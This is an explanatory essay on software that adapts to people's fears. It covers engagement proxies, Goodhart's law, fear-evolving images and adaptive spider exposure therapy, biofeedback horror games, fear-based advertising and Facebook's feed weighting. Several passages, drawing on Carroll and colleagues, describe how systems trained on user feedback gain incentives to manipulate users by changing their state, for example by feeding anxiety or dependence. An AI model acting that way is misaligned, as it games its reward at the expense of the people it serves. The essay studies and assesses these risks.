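# Using a person's fears as a training signal: how systems that adapt to psychological vulnerabilities can cause harm, and how to judge them

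## What it means to train a system on a person's fears

Some software changes its behaviour according to how people react to it. A video app recommends more of whatever a viewer watches to the end. Developers train chatbots toward answers that users rate highly, and a few horror games and phobia treatments adjust what they show according to the user's pulse. Such a system trains on a person's fears when the fear, or something it makes the person do, raises the number the system is trained to increase. This can happen without anyone measuring fear. If an anxious viewer spends longer watching frightening clips, and the app trains on viewing time, her fear affects the training data.

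People played on each other's fears long before software existed, but doing so used to require knowing the person. The philosopher Joel Rudinow observed in 1978 that people hide their weaknesses, often from themselves, so few would-be manipulators know enough people well enough to exploit those weaknesses routinely. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, quote Rudinow and argue that information technology has removed this limit, because constant data collection reveals an individual's particular weaknesses, including "specific fears, anxieties, hopes, and desires".

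### The feedback loop

The system acts, a log or sensor records the person's reaction, and a training procedure adjusts the system to get more of that reaction.

Take a video app and a viewer who is afraid of flying. For each kind of clip the app stores an estimate of how many minutes she will watch, and every estimate starts at 2. The app shows her footage of an aircraft in trouble and she watches for 7 minutes. A simple learning rule then moves the estimate part of the way toward what happened:

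new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (minutes watched − old estimate)

The result is 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3. If she watches a second such clip for 7 minutes, the estimate rises to 3.8, and a third raises it to about 4.4. The app mostly shows the kind of clip with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another kind in case it does better. The estimate for cookery clips is still 2, so she gets more clips of aircraft in trouble. Commercial systems replace this table with models that predict from many features, and a chatbot's training adjusts the wording of replies instead of the order of clips, but both use the number in the same way.

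The minutes watched are the training signal, or reward, which is the measured quantity that training pushes up. A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is another example of a reward. The company presumably wants viewers who are glad to have the app, but it can't measure gladness directly, so it uses minutes as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and a school that teaches to the test can raise the marks without educating anyone better. This tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it is called Goodhart's law. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applies the point to user feedback, noting that a system can sometimes raise its reward by influencing the person who gives the feedback, without doing that person any good.

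Engagement, the proxy that matters most for commercial products, is how much people use a product, measured in clicks, minutes, messages or return visits. Someone who opens a news app nine times before lunch is highly engaged, whether or not she enjoys it. Systems with bodily sensors often measure arousal instead, meaning physical activation such as sweating or a faster pulse. Arousal accompanies excitement and surprise as well as fear. A roller coaster, for example, raises passengers' pulses whether they love the ride or want to get off.

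A vulnerability is a trait or state that makes a person easier to influence or harm. It may last for decades, like a phobia, or be temporary, like the first weeks after a bereavement. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could tell from posts and pictures when teenagers felt "anxious", "nervous" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements but did not deny that it could.

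Personalisation means changing what a system does according to what it knows or infers about the individual user, as when an online shop shows running shoes to someone who has just bought running socks. Keeping a separate table of estimates for one viewer is also personalisation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but warns that a model with accurate information about someone's emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its appeals to those specific vulnerabilities, whereas advertising and propaganda have to work on a broad public.

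### Three ways for fear to enter

Fear can enter the loop as a named target, as a by-product, or through relief.

Designers can make fear an explicit part of a system's objective. A horror game may try to raise the player's pulse, and a phobia treatment may try to keep a patient's distress bearable. Games have long adapted to players. *AI-Native Games* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of games built around generative AI, gives the example of *Left 4 Dead*, whose "AI Director" changes the pacing, the number of enemies and the supplies according to how the player is doing. Older systems like this choose among materials and settings that the developers prepared. A game that calls a generative model during play can produce new material, so it might try more things on a frightened player. When fear is an open target like this, the person at least usually knows what the product is for.

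Fear is a by-product when designers reward something else, usually attention, and alarming material happens to hold attention. The example of the viewer and the aircraft is of this kind. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that recommendation systems have picked up on features such as sensational wording, or whether a post makes people angry, and ranked those posts higher because they drew engagement. They cite as evidence that companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait by hand. They also grant that at least part of the spread of such posts probably comes from how people share and what publishers supply. The evidence therefore shows that systems can learn this behaviour and may have done so, but not that they caused the spread.

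When the signal is relief, the system is rewarded for calming the person. Someone afraid of cancer asks a chatbot about a mole, gets a soothing answer, feels better and gives it a thumbs-up. By evening the worry has returned, and the person goes back to the chatbot. The product has gained a good rating and a return visit, and it will keep gaining them as long as the fear keeps returning. Whether repeated reassurance helps keep a fear alive is a clinical question, but the system is rewarded either way. This pattern is also the hardest of the three to notice, because nothing frightening appears on the screen and each reply looks kind when read alone.

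None of this requires malice or a machine that understands fear. The aircraft calculation, for example, measures only minutes, and no quantity in it stands for fear. Carroll and colleagues make this precise by saying that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. At step *x* the user is in state *s<sub>x</sub>*, the system takes an action *a<sub>x</sub>*, and it receives a reward *r<sub>x</sub>*. If training aims to maximise the sum of the rewards over many steps, an action can increase that sum by changing the user's later state *s<sub>x+k</sub>*, provided that the changed user yields more reward. A more anxious viewer or a more dependent questioner may be in such a state.

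The length of time over which the system optimises therefore matters. A system that optimises only for immediate viewing time can still select an alarming clip because it keeps the person watching. Making someone more fearful over several weeks requires either a system that optimises over a longer period or engineers who repeatedly retrain and retune a short-term one, keeping whichever version does best for the company in the long run. Language models can also learn manipulation from the many examples in human writing.

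A system may have an incentive to frighten people without doing so. It may have too little data or training, or it may have learned another way of earning its reward. Optimising for engagement is a good reason to check whether a system frightens people, but it doesn't prove that the system does.

### "Playtest"

The best-known statement of the worry is "Playtest", a 2016 episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*. Cooper, an American traveller in London, takes paid work testing a game. A technician puts an implant in the back of his neck, and the company's owner explains that a neural network will adapt a horror game to his fears. Cooper meets a spider, then his childhood bully, then a huge spider with the bully's face. His father died of Alzheimer's disease, and Cooper later begins to lose his own memory.

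The implant is the main piece of fiction. It reads Cooper's fears directly from his brain, almost instantly, while existing systems have to infer a fear from outward reactions over repeated trials and can easily get it wrong. The ending is also fiction and has little to do with the worry about adaptive systems. The whole ordeal lasts 0.04 seconds, and Cooper dies because a phone call from his mother interferes with the device. The adaptation, in which each reaction shapes the next thing the person sees, does carry over to real products.

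The story is also misleading because Cooper knows he is playing a horror game. People who open a news feed or ask a chatbot about a mole haven't agreed to be frightened, and the product can adapt to their fears without a horror setting.

### Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

Influencing someone through fear is not always wrong. A forecaster who warns of a hurricane is right to try to frighten people. Susser and colleagues distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation by how each works. They define persuasion as offering reasons that the person can weigh, and coercion as removing the person's other options. Both happen in the open. A manipulator instead steers someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly", by finding and exploiting weak spots in how that person decides. Covert here means that the person is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it.

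A system can play on a person's fears without lying. In an example from Carroll and colleagues that fits the nervous flyer, someone who does not want you to board a plane can tell you about real recent crashes.

This definition suits feeds and chatbots well because few users can see why they were shown a particular item or sentence. But it has two weaknesses that matter for systems trained on a person's fears.

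Some manipulation is visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes among its standard examples dwelling on something a person fears, and heightening that fear, to change her mind. It objects to the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because people usually notice guilt trips and nagging, and yet we call them manipulative. An app whose notifications play on a user's dread could be just as obvious. A rival account treats manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, where an emotion is faulty if it does not suit the situation. On this account, a graphic warning about smoking seems acceptable even when smokers learn nothing new from it, because the danger is about as bad as the picture suggests. Feeding a phobia is wrong because the fear is already out of proportion to the danger. But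 the trickery account also has trouble explaining why nagging is manipulative, and philosophers have not settled on a definition.

The other weak point is the word "intentionally". If nobody at the company meant to frighten anyone, it is unclear whose intention would count. Carroll and colleagues suggest judging intent by whether the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions would affect its objective, which does not require supposing that it has a mind. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence over the person. They admit that there is no agreed way to measure this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which interpret the European Union's AI law, do not require that any human intended the manipulation. Their example is a system that learns manipulative techniques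 because training on human feedback can reward them. Incidental behaviour does not count, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions.

The same guidelines define exploitation of a vulnerability as objectively making use of it in a way that harms the person or others. They use "vulnerability" broadly to include emotional and cognitive susceptibility, although the ban that uses the term protects a narrower set of people. Exploitation is often the easier charge for an assessor to examine because it depends only on whether the system uses the weakness and whether harm follows, not on secrecy or anyone's purpose.

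An assessor who finds a manipulative technique in a product still needs separate evidence of whether it harms users. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always harms people because it undermines their autonomy, the capacity to decide for their own reasons. A published reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, answers that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to be tested empirically. The reply seems right at least about the need for testing.

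### What an assessor has to find out

Somebody who must judge a particular product can take the matter in this order:

1. Can the system learn what frightens this particular person? It needs a reaction that it can record, and enough occasions to tell fear apart from excitement or plain interest.
2. Does using the fear raise its reward? The answer depends on what the developers count and over how long a period. A "no" is reassuring but does not quite clear a language model, which may have copied the tactic from human writing.
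3. Does it treat vulnerable people differently? Averages over all users are a poor guide, because a system can behave well with nearly everyone and badly with a few.
4. Are those people worse off than they would have been otherwise? "Otherwise" has to mean something definite, such as no product at all, a feed in plain date order, or a competitor's app, and the choice can change the answer.
5. What can the designer, the clinician or the regulator do about it? That depends on which part of the loop carries the fear. Taking away a pulse sensor will not help much if minutes watched give the system the same information.

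## Whether a system can learn what frightens one person

The app in the aircraft example learned only that its viewer kept watching, not that she was afraid of flying. Finding out what a particular person fears is harder, and researchers have mostly tried it with volunteers, using fear ratings and skin sensors that a news feed doesn't have.

### Breeding frightening pictures

Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2024), in *Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience*, showed 20 people a series of AI-generated animals and used an algorithm to evolve new ones from the viewers' reactions. Their image generator works from a list of 768 numbers that represents a picture's content, so changing the numbers changes the picture. A search through all 768 never settled on any kind of picture. The researchers therefore analysed 2,700 animal images, found the 80 main directions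 in which they differ, and limited the algorithm to those, so that every image it produced was some sort of animal.

The algorithm worked in batches of eight images. A participant rated how much fear each image caused on a ten-point scale, while a wearable sensor recorded skin conductance, a measure of how easily electric current passes through the skin, which rises with sweating. The algorithm then recombined the number lists, favouring images with high scores, and the generator produced eight new pictures from them. Ten generations made 80 pictures in total.

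The researchers ran the procedure in three conditions. The score was the fear rating in one, the skin response in another, and a random number in the third, which served as a control. The control was needed because people may become jumpier or more bored simply from sitting through 80 pictures.

Over the last three generations, people rated the images bred using fear ratings 1.67 points higher than the control images and 1.72 points higher than the images bred using skin conductance. Selecting images by skin conductance did no better than selecting them at random.

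The skin signal did influence which animals appeared, though. Most of the images evolved using it became insects, as they did when the algorithm used ratings, while the control images tended towards mammals. The signal apparently carried enough information to steer the search towards animals that people commonly fear, but not enough to find the frightening versions of them. Valevicius and colleagues interpret this as a gap between conscious fear and the body's response. Sensor noise could also explain part of it, since a weak signal might be enough to select the broad category but not the details.

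*Pilot study of an anxiety induction method applying generative artificial intelligence* describes a similar split between reported anxiety and bodily measures. Researchers used mixed reality, which places images in the viewer's real surroundings, to show 34 healthy adults AI-generated pictures of worries. The participants reported more anxiety after these than after neutral pictures, but their heart rate and skin conductance did not rise significantly. A system that relied on those two measures would have missed most of the reported increase. TU Dresden's *Worry Gallery paper published* (2026) adds that the pictures were personalised and that the effect was strongest when people found them realistic and accurate.

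In the image experiment, the algorithm learned far more from participants' ratings than from their pulse, so a pulse sensor does not necessarily let a product learn more about fear than a rating button does. However, the participants were answering a question about fear, whereas a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects approval.

It's less clear that the algorithm found images specific to one person's fears. Many people dislike insects, so a fixed slideshow of insects might have worked nearly as well as 80 images bred for one viewer. The researchers compared their method with random selection, which is much easier to beat. Skoltech's *Researchers developed a neural network-based approach for analyzing scary personal experiences* (2026), which announced the version in the journal *Psychiatry and Clinical Neurosciences*, quotes co-author Gurgen Soghoyan as saying that the team had successfully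 personalised the images. One could test whether personalisation adds something by breeding images for one person and checking whether they frighten that person more than they frighten other people.

The team says it aims to help people overcome phobias, and Soghoyan points to the value of producing pictures of a given intensity. The researchers next plan to use brain scans as the signal. This would bring the method a little closer to the implant in "Playtest", although a company cannot put a brain scanner in a phone.

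### Spiders adjusted to the patient

Exposure therapy treats a phobia by having the person meet the feared thing in controlled steps until the fear weakens. Someone afraid of spiders might start with cartoons and end with a live spider nearby. When the spiders are virtual, a therapist usually has to choose each one by hand. Athar Mahmoudi-Nejad and two colleagues at the University of Alberta have been building a program that chooses them automatically.

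Because of the pandemic, Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2021), in *Arachnophobia Exposure Therapy using Experience-driven Procedural Content Generation via Reinforcement Learning (EDPCGRL)*, first tested the idea on 100 virtual patients. Each patient was a formula, with weights based on a survey of 194 people who feared spiders. For one of them,

stress = 1.37 × (0.97 × leg movement + 0.87 × amount of movement + 0.07 × closeness + 0.63 × size + 0.67 × hair + 0.77 × colour)

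Hair is 0 or 1 and every other feature is 0, 1 or 2, which puts stress on a scale from 0 to 10. For this simulated patient, bringing the spider from far away to very close adds only about 0.2 points, while making it walk like a spider instead of standing still adds about 2.7. A program that always moved the spider closer would barely raise this patient's stress. The learning program adapted to the simulated patients faster than older search methods did. Unlike real people, though, these patients don't get used to spiders or become distracted.

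The version for real people takes as input the current spider's six features and an anxiety estimate from 0 to 10, which it computes from skin conductance. Every 20 seconds it changes one feature by one step, for example from small to medium-sized or from standing to walking. The features allow 486 possible spiders. The system learns much as the video app did, except that it keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each possible change to each spider. It picks a change at random 5% of the time.

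The reward follows a bell curve around a level that a therapist would choose. *Spiders Based on Anxiety* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2024) gives an example, lightly adapted from logs, with a target of 7. A spider that produced a reading of 4 earned a reward of 0.47. The program made it move more, and the reading rose to 6 and the reward to 0.93. Then the program made the spider jump, which brought the reading to 7 and the reward to its maximum of 1. A higher reading would have lowered the reward. By the formula in the 2021 paper, a reading of 10 earns 0.47, the same as a reading of 4.

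For the main test, the team recruited 22 people without a spider phobia. Each person spent two 280-second sessions with a spider, which the learning program controlled in one session and a program with fixed rules controlled in the other. Participants relaxed in a virtual landscape for two minutes before the first session and relaxed again before the second. Half of them met the learner first. The target was 3 for the first half of each session and 7 for the second half.

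| | Learning program | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| People whose skin conductance rose with the higher target | 22 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| People who reported more distress with the higher target | 19 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| Typical miss at target 7, skin conductance (0 to 10) | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Typical miss at target 7, reported distress (0 to 100) | 30 | 39 |

The typical misses are the square roots of the team's published mean squared errors. The learner was significantly more accurate on both measures at the higher target, with no significant difference at the lower one. With a target of 7, though, the average skin reading rose only from about 4 to 6. Nineteen participants found the learner's spider the more stressful of the two. Seventeen also found it more exciting, and skin conductance can't distinguish fear from excitement.

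Skin conductance worked better here than in the image experiment, perhaps because the program could change only a spider, so a rise in sweating probably had something to do with spiders. A crude signal can be good enough when the designer has already narrowed the content to one kind of feared thing. The spider program also used a different measure, the slow-moving level of skin conductance over 20 seconds, whereas the image experiment used brief responses to individual pictures.

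A session had room for only about 14 of the 486 spiders. That is enough for the program to work towards a more frightening spider, but hardly enough to map someone's fears.

The fixed rules may also have been a weak comparison. In the published table, a rule makes the spider large only if the current reading minus the target, divided by 10, is below −0.8. With a target of 7 and a reading that can't go below 0, this figure never falls below −0.7, so the spider is never large. The table also rules out a jumping spider, but the team's example of the rules in use includes one, so the software may not have followed the table strictly. If it did, part of the learner's advantage came from having scarier spiders available.

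The team separately tried to show that different people fear different spiders. They took the spider that produced each participant's highest reading and sorted these spiders into eight groups. Four people reacted most to small, hairless spiders that jumped and moved a lot, and two reacted most to large black ones that kept their distance. People also reacted more strongly to spiders from their own group than to the rest, but partly because the team had assigned them to groups by their strongest reaction. A single stray reading could put someone in the wrong group. The finding fits the earlier survey, but it would be much firmer if the same people reacted most to the same spiders on another day.

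*Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2025), a shorter account of the same study, stresses that the experiment tested whether the system could produce a given level of anxiety, not whether it helps anyone recover. The team excluded people with arachnophobia because none of its members was a qualified therapist. People with the phobia might be easier for the system to read, since they react more strongly, or harder to read if they look away from the spider.

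### Holding a level or pushing it up

A level that a system tries to hold is called a set point. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating down at 23. Write s for measured stress and s* for the therapist's target. A simple reward for holding the target is

reward = −|s − s*|

where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever way it goes. The Alberta team's bell curve has a different shape but also peaks at the target. A system built to frighten people as much as possible would have

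reward = s

Suppose the target is 5 and four spiders produce these readings:

| Measured stress | Reward for holding 5 | Reward for maximising |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | −2 | 7 |
| 9 | −4 | 9 |

At a reading of 2, both systems have reason to try a scarier spider. At 5, the first system has reached its target, but the second can still gain by raising the reading. At 7, the first should make the spider milder. The second never has a reason to do that, because it treats every higher reading as better, up to 10.

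The same sensor, spiders and learning method can serve either purpose. An assessor therefore has to ask for the reward formula, because a demonstration at low stress would look the same in both cases.

The target's value also matters. If someone sets s* to 10 on a scale that ends at 10, the first reward becomes s − 10, which ranks spiders exactly as the second reward does. A set point limits the person's reaction but not the material. As patients get used to spiders, their readings fall, and the system responds with more frightening spiders. Exposure therapy is supposed to escalate this way, with a therapist in charge and a patient who wants to get better. An entertainment product that held its users at a constant level of fear would also have to keep escalating.

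### Horror games, consent and stopping

Games that respond to the player's body are older than either of these experiments. *Affective Game Computing* (Yannakakis and Melhart, 2023) describes a feedback loop like the video app's, except that a model estimates what the player feels and the game adapts to keep the experience within bounds the designers set. One example, StartleMart, is set in a supermarket and designed to treat post-traumatic stress disorder. It uses the patient's skin conductance to decide when to trigger war sounds, stressful encounters and flashbacks.

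The best-known commercial example is *Nevermind*, a 2015 horror game in which the player enters the minds of trauma patients to recover their memories. Reynolds, the game's designer, explains how it adapts in an early account, also titled *Nevermind* (2013). A chest strap measures the player's heart rate, and the game becomes harder when it detects arousal. For instance, the screen may fog over when the player is tense. The game returns to its easier default when the player calms down.

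Reynolds's rule rewards calm. Fear makes the game harder, which may add to a player's stress, but players win by relaxing. According to MIT Technology Review's *keep calm and play on video games that track your heart rate* (2015), the aim is to teach players to notice and manage their own tension. As Reynolds describes it, the game also doesn't search for any player's particular fear, since the same rule applies to everyone.

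Other designs do the opposite. *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (2026), a review of systems that use body signals in virtual and mixed reality, describes a game that tries to keep players engaged by sending more enemies over a wider area when skin conductance suggests their arousal is falling. In a test, 90% of the players noticed that the number of enemies changed. *Can You Keep Calm?* (2025) mentions *Caroline*, a horror game that adjusts its difficulty to the player's heart rate and motivated players more than a version that did not adapt. It also mentions researchers who improved players' experience of the shooter *Half-Life 2* by changing its horror elements in response to body signals. It is therefore hard to object to all such games, because some people enjoy a game more when it reacts to their fear.

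Whether players know about the adaptation is a separate matter. *Development of Biofeedback Mechanisms in a Procedural Environment Using Biometric Sensors* (2013), a plan for a survival-horror prototype, proposed comparing a version that shows players the adaptation with one that hides it. Someone who buys a horror game has agreed to be scared, but hasn't necessarily agreed to let the game read her pulse and act on it. *Nevermind* lets players agree to the first without the second. Its developer, Flying Mollusk, tells players on its *Biofeedback* page that they can play without any sensor, and the Xbox version has no sensing at all.

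Consent also has to cover what happens when things go badly. In the Alberta experiment, participants signed a consent form, the program changed only one feature at a time, and it would stop automatically if someone reached maximum anxiety. The automatic stop could fail, however, because the range of skin conductance differs from person to person. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues assumed a maximum of 20 microsiemens for everyone, because finding each person's real maximum would have meant startling them. Someone whose skin conductance is 2 when relaxed and 8 in a panic would score only 3.3 out of 10 at the height of panic. With a target of 7, the program would keep making the spider more frightening and would never stop automatically. Participants could also report their distress continuously, and a stop button or a rule based on those reports would not have this problem.

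People may also need an explanation afterwards. In *Playable Pressure*, Argasiński (2026) analyses the design documents of a virtual-reality trainer for emergency crews. Screaming casualties and hostile bystanders could appear when an instructor chose or, in a proposed version, in response to the trainee's bodily reactions. He argues that trainee and instructor should be able to reconstruct later why an event appeared and what choices the trainee had. For a horror game, this might mean keeping a record of which reactions led to which scares, which would also be useful to an assessor.

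### Inferring fears without sensors

Feeds and chatbots work from clicks, pauses, searches and text rather than readings from electrodes on a person's palm. Yannakakis and Melhart treat a player's actions as legitimate but indirect evidence of emotion. In their example, a player who barely interacts with the game may be planning the next quest, talking on the phone or bored. Seven minutes spent on a plane crash video are just as ambiguous, because the viewer might be a nervous flyer or an airline pilot.

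A feed makes up for this with repetition, since it may observe a viewer for years, while the spider program had 280 seconds. If a viewer lingers on turbulence and emergency landings, skips the air shows, and searches for crash statistics the night before a trip, fear becomes a better explanation than an interest in aviation. As in the aircraft example, the feed can keep showing her turbulence without inferring that she is afraid. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues name recommender systems as another possible use for their general framework.

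Published accuracy figures mostly concern broad traits and diagnoses, not particular fears. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) predicted the personalities of more than 50,000 volunteers from the pages they had liked on Facebook. Their predictions of emotional stability, which is low in people who worry a lot, had a correlation of 0.30 with the volunteers' questionnaire scores. That accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores, so the predictions are nearly useless for judging one person but could be worth money to an advertiser targeting millions of people.

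Text can reveal somewhat more. Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, analysed the posts of 683 hospital patients, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. Using only posts from before the diagnosis, their model could tell which of two patients, one diagnosed and one not, had depression 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both studies predate today's language models, and neither examined phobias.

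People tell chatbots what they are afraid of. Someone who asks about a mole every evening reveals her fear directly, along with which answers calmed her. If the chatbot stores past conversations, the accuracy of trait prediction hardly matters for her. It still matters for people who hide their fears or don't recognise them.

### Advertising to the fearful

Advertisers have an obvious use for this information, but the evidence that they use it is thinner than the public debate suggests. The best-known case is the Facebook document leaked in 2017 about teenagers who felt anxious or useless. Facebook answered that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at the company, told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook had shared such information with advertisers, and described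 beauty advertisements reaching girls who had just deleted a selfie. Meta, as the company is now called, rejected her testimony as "divorced from reality". The document is good evidence that the company studied these feelings, but whether advertisers ever acted on them is still disputed.

Zarouali and colleagues (2022) tested such matching in *Using a Personality-Profiling Algorithm to Investigate Political Microtargeting*. They used an algorithm to estimate how extraverted people were from their writing, then showed them political advertisements that did or did not suit the result. These included emotional advertisements that used fear to suit introverts and enthusiasm to suit extraverts. The matching advertisements were more persuasive. However, the algorithm sorted people by one broad trait and did not identify what any of them feared.

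Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no such advantage when GPT-4 wrote political messages for more than 8,000 people. Messages tailored to a person's characteristics were on average no more persuasive than untailored ones. The tailoring used demographic and political information rather than fears or emotions, so the two results can both be right. Neither experiment tested an advertisement built around a fear the person had disclosed, which is the case that matters most here.

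Companies that run chatbots now have the data to learn what frightens a particular person. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise content and advertisements, starting that December in most countries. It said, for example, that a chat about hiking could lead to advertisements for boots, and promised not to use conversations about health, religion, politics and several other sensitive subjects for advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, choosing them partly by the topic of the conversation. It said advertisers would not see the chats, advertisements would not affect the answers, and none would appear near sensitive topics such as mental health.

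These exclusions are defined by subject, and many fears fall outside the subjects named. For example, a person who asks every night whether the back door is secure is talking about locks, and an advertisement for a burglar alarm would suit that conversation. An outside researcher could test whether the fear itself leads to more advertisements by comparing anxious and matter-of-fact conversations about the same lock.

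## What feeds and chatbots are rewarded for

A feed or chatbot that can work out what frightens someone may or may not use that fear, depending on whether doing so raises a metric that the developers train the product on or use to choose between versions of it. Companies tend to describe their goals with words like "meaningful" and "helpful", so an assessor usually has to find out which metric they use.

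### Tracing the objective

An evaluator can start by listing every reaction the product records, such as clicks, seconds watched, comments, ratings and whether the person comes back the next day. The evaluator can then ask the developers which of these signals they use for ranking or training, and how much each one counts.

A company can leave return visits out of training and still pick, every month, the version that brings the most people back. Over many releases, this has much the same effect as training on return visits. Anyone judging the system therefore also needs to know which measurements managers look at when they choose a version to release.

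For each signal that counts, ask whether a frightened person would produce more of it. Fear can push most signals either way:

| Signal | How fear could raise it | How fear could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The person wants to know how bad the danger is | The person avoids the subject |
| Viewing time | She keeps watching to see how it ends | She closes the video |
| Comment or share | She warns her friends | She doesn't want to alarm them |
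| Thumbs-up or heart | The reply calms her | The reply alarms her |
| Return visit | The worry comes back and she checks again | The app upsets her and she deletes it |

Common sense won't settle which effect is larger, and some of the measurements have surprised the people who made them.

### How a feed turns reactions into a score

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the usual method of ranking a feed in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A fast first step cuts the available posts down to a few hundred. A model then predicts how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or otherwise engage with each one, mostly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. The user sees the posts in roughly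 descending order of score, with adjustments such as a limit on how many come from one source.

Facebook has called its version "meaningful social interactions" since 2018. Narayanan pieced the formula together from the company's public descriptions and from documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked:

score = closeness to the poster × (weight of a like × chance of a like + weight of a comment × chance of a comment + …)

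A like counted as 1 in 2018, an emoji reaction as 5, and a comment or a reshare as 30. Suppose two equally close friends post a holiday photo and a warning about a prowler, and the model makes these (invented) predictions:

| | Weight | Holiday photo | Prowler warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 4% |
| Comment | 30 | 1% | 2% |
| Reshare | 30 | 0.1% | 3% |
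| **Score** | | **0.63** | **1.75** |

The photo is four times as likely to get a like, but the warning scores nearly three times as high. About half of the warning's score comes from the chance of a reshare.

In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight from 30 to 1.5. If only that weight changes, the warning's score drops to about 0.90 and the photo's to 0.60, so the warning still comes first, now mainly because of the comments. Narayanan suspects something similar happened on Facebook. Comments kept a high weight, and divisive posts attract comments, so the change may have backfired. He adds that nobody outside the company can be sure without more documents.

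Other platforms rank content by different measures. According to Narayanan, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them until 2012. This filled the site with misleading thumbnails, and the company switched to expected viewing time. TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and playing time, and gives extra credit when someone watches to the end.

Platforms also prefer reactions that take no effort, because they get far more of them. YouTube's engineers said in 2016 that they trained on what people watched instead of on ratings or surveys, since they had orders of magnitude more viewing data. But watching doesn't imply approval, and the nervous flyer's 7 minutes count in full even if she wishes she hadn't watched.

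The calculation leaves out some reactions. Narayanan gives the example of advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that these succeed if a tiny fraction of viewers click out of morbid curiosity, and the advertising system does not count everyone who leaves the page in disgust. An assessor should therefore ask what the product records when someone recoils.

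Two more of his examples show why release decisions matter. In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to push such posts down the feed. The model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker version. How often people opened the app had therefore changed the feed, even though it wasn't in the ranking formula. In another test, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. If the company had stopped measuring after a few weeks, it would have wrongly concluded that sending more notifications was in its interest.

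### When "angry" was worth five likes

In 2017 Facebook began counting an emoji reaction as five likes. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* summarises a Washington Post investigation of internal documents. It quotes a Facebook staff member's warning that the change could fill feeds with more controversial posts than agreeable ones.

The headlines about this policy were a little unfair, because Facebook did not single out anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that the higher weight applied to all five of the new emoji ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry"). A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Because the two had equal weights, "love" contributed more points across the site by the same ratio. That is a good answer to the charge that Facebook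 mainly promoted anger, but an individual post that enraged its readers still earned five points for every "angry" reaction.

Some people used the angry emoji to complain about a post. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had encouraged people to use it on posts they disliked. They had no way of knowing that this would bring them more posts like those.

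Facebook took years to change the weight of emoji reactions in its feed. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, internal research in 2018 found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, "civic toxicity" or low-quality news, and surveys showed that users disliked seeing the angry emoji on their own posts. The Hill reports that the company dropped a proposal to lower the weight of reactions at the last moment in 2019, then cut it to one and a half likes in 2020. Later it reduced the weight of "angry" to zero. *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short summary of the same investigation, adds that this last change did not affect engagement. If so, the company could have made it earlier without losing engagement.

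Facebook had an emoji for anger but not for fear. A frightened reader could press "wow", "sad" or "angry", write a comment, or pass the warning on. An assessor therefore can't determine from these documents how much fear the feed rewarded. The documents do show how a company can set a weight for one reason and learn about its side effects from its own researchers a year later.

A published formula may also be incomplete. Narayanan's reconstruction has no manual weights for different types of post, but *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that Facebook weighted live video up to 600 times more heavily than other posts, then lowered the maximum to 60 times after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. An assessor should ask for every multiplier that applies to a post, including any that engineers added after the main calculation.

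### Whether fear attracts attention

The best experimental evidence on clicking comes from Upworthy, an American website famous for clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for a story, showed them to readers at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. Each experiment compared headlines for the same story, which isolates the effect of the wording.

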